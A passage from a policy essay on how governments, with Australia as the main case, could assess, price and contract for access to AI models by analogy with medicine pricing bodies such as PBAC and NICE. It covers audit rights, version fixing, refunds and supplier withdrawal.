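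The benefit can be as uncertain as the comparator. Saving staff time doesn't necessarily reduce costs or improve care, and faster work at one stage can create more checking or investigations at another. For example, Anthropic cites a four-week pilot in Utah in which 71 percent of 34 programmers reported saving at least 20 hours, an eighth of a full-time month. But the programmers estimated the saving themselves, Anthropic describes no comparison group, and the state gains only if they used the time for something useful.

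The committee also has to include the cost of installing and monitoring the product and training staff. If monitoring B costs the department $200,000 a year more than monitoring A, and B handles 500,000 cases a year, the extra cost is $0.40 a case and B's ceiling falls from $4.40 to $4.

Hill and colleagues also describe "evidence decay", in which good evidence loses its relevance because the supplier or the hospital has changed the model, the instructions or the data it uses. They recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use. Changes such as a new purpose, more autonomy or weaker safeguards would always prompt a review. Signs of harm or higher costs in real use would prompt one too.

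Strict triggers could encourage suppliers to make changes quietly, while loose ones would let important changes through unchecked. NICE often promised to review its guidance on medicines after a set period but rarely did so, partly because other work took priority. Hill and colleagues therefore suggest conditional recommendations, which keep a product available only while its supplier continues to collect evidence and which state the grounds for stopping. They consider version-specific guidance moderately feasible for NICE. Requiring suppliers to set out changes in advance would take longer to introduce.

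### Terms other than price

A low price is of little use if the developer can replace or withdraw the model the next day. An access agreement would therefore need terms besides price. A state could negotiate these as a buyer or make them conditions of listing the model.

| Term | What the agreement would settle | Why it matters or where it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Which agencies, professions or businesses have access | Broad access spreads the benefit but also the chance of misuse |
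| Identity checks | Who verifies users, and what they verify | Anthropic couldn't check nationality in June 2026, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone |
| Staged access | When each wider group gets the model | Australian organisations missed the first wave of access to Mythos Preview |
| Fixed versions | How long the developer keeps the assessed version available | An old version may keep security faults that a newer one has fixed |
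| Notice before withdrawal | How many months' warning users get | They need time to test a replacement |
| Continuity of supply | Minimum capacity, and a backup if service stops | A company can't promise to disobey its own government |
| Data location | Where the developer stores and processes users' data | Local storage doesn't by itself prevent foreign control of the service |
| Audit rights | What outside examiners may test and inspect | Developers will want to protect trade secrets |
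| Volume caps | The most that users can spend or consume | A low cap can stop useful work halfway through the year |
| Refunds for poor performance | The promised standard, and the payment if the model misses it | Someone independent has to measure performance |

Several of these terms conflict. Keeping the model version unchanged means the evidence behind its listing still applies, but a developer that finds a dangerous way around the model's safeguards should fix it at once. The agreement could allow urgent safety fixes without permission if the developer tells the authority and repeats an agreed set of tests. Any other change would wait until the authority had seen the test results.

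Continuity of access is the hardest term to guarantee. The Strategist calls for a contractual promise that no foreign directive can trigger the "off-switch", but an American company would have to obey a lawful American order regardless of the contract. A copy of the weights on Australian government computers would give better protection. Merchant points out that the copy would lose value as newer models appear, and that Australia would need permission for each update. It could still keep essential services running while officials negotiated.

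Refunds are easier to design. Suppose model B's developer promises an error rate of no more than 7 percent, and an audit finds 9 percent over 100,000 cases. The department spent $60 correcting each of the 2,000 extra errors, so the developer would owe it $120,000. The auditor should check a random sample, because counting only the errors that users report would probably understate the error rate.

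Volume terms have a precedent in risk-sharing agreements for medicines, under which manufacturers may refund all spending above an agreed level. AI developers would probably resist such a term, since every extra request uses computing power that they could sell to someone else. GSA takes a simpler approach and advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

American experience suggests that contracts can't fully replace regulation. A draft GSA contract clause would have covered data control, government testing, freedom to switch suppliers, American sourcing and limits on a developer's right to refuse lawful uses. A Lawfare article calls some of these requirements overdue and others wildly inconsistent with how companies normally sell software. Another article, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026), calls regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly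 inadequate", and argues that the government's greater failure has been its inability to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI commercially. If the US government struggles to get audit rights, a smaller buyer acting alone will struggle more. A law that made those rights a condition of listing would spare each agency from negotiating them separately.

### Small buyers

A developer could lose a small country's business without much harm to its revenue. Data-centre investors can also go to other countries. Merchant counts about US$16.5 billion in disclosed commitments to Australia by large American cloud companies, compared with US$18.1 billion to Japan and US$36.2 billion to India.

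She thinks Australia could make itself more useful to the United States by refining critical minerals, hosting the computers that train American models and testing models for security risks. A second refinery could raise Australia's projected share of the gallium processed outside China from 32 to 55 percent. Australia wouldn't threaten to withhold any of this, because a threat would damage the alliance that makes the offer valuable. The plan would take years and assumes that Washington will reward a helpful ally. The June suspension of Fable 5 gives some reason to doubt that it will.

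Small states could also buy together, as American state and local governments now can under the OneGov discounts. They could focus on smaller requests, such as six months' notice before withdrawal or a promise to charge Australians no more than Americans. Developers are more likely to agree to these than to a 50 percent discount, because they would give up much less.

### Falling prices

PBAC meets three times a year, and AI companies can release several models between meetings. Suppose that soon after the committee sets a ceiling of $4.40 a case for model B, a competitor offers equally accurate model C for $2.50. B would then be worth only $2.50, and a department that had agreed to pay $4.40 for two years would overpay by $1.90 a case.

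The committee could avoid this by approving a formula for the ceiling instead of a fixed number. It would decide how to measure errors, what they cost and what counts as a comparator, and officials would recalculate the ceiling whenever a new model passed the same tests. Under a percentage discount, the price paid also falls automatically when the list price falls, but it rises with the list price too, so the agreement should cap the list price as well.

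If competition is already driving prices down, the state may not need a committee to review them. Merchant describes the present as a buyer's market, but she expects companies to be able to raise prices as customers become dependent and computing power becomes scarce. Price review would be most useful where an agency depends on one supplier and can't easily switch. For ordinary office use, where several models will do, a competitive tender is quicker and probably just as good.

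### Refusal to launch

A developer that dislikes the terms may not offer its model, as drug companies have done with medicines in Australia. A company that already runs an online service can open it to another country at little extra cost, which makes this less likely for AI. But when computing power is scarce, every request from a low-price country takes capacity from customers who would pay more. Developers may also fear that other countries will demand the same low price, though confidential rebates like those for medicines would ease this concern.

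If a state made an agreed price a condition of deployment, a failed negotiation would keep the model from every business and household in the country. If it negotiated a price only for public purchases, the government would have to use another model if talks failed, but everyone else could still buy this one. Australia decided separately whether to allow the sale of donanemab and whether to fund it. A state that wanted to bargain over the price of AI would have good reason to do the same, and to refuse permission to sell only on safety grounds.
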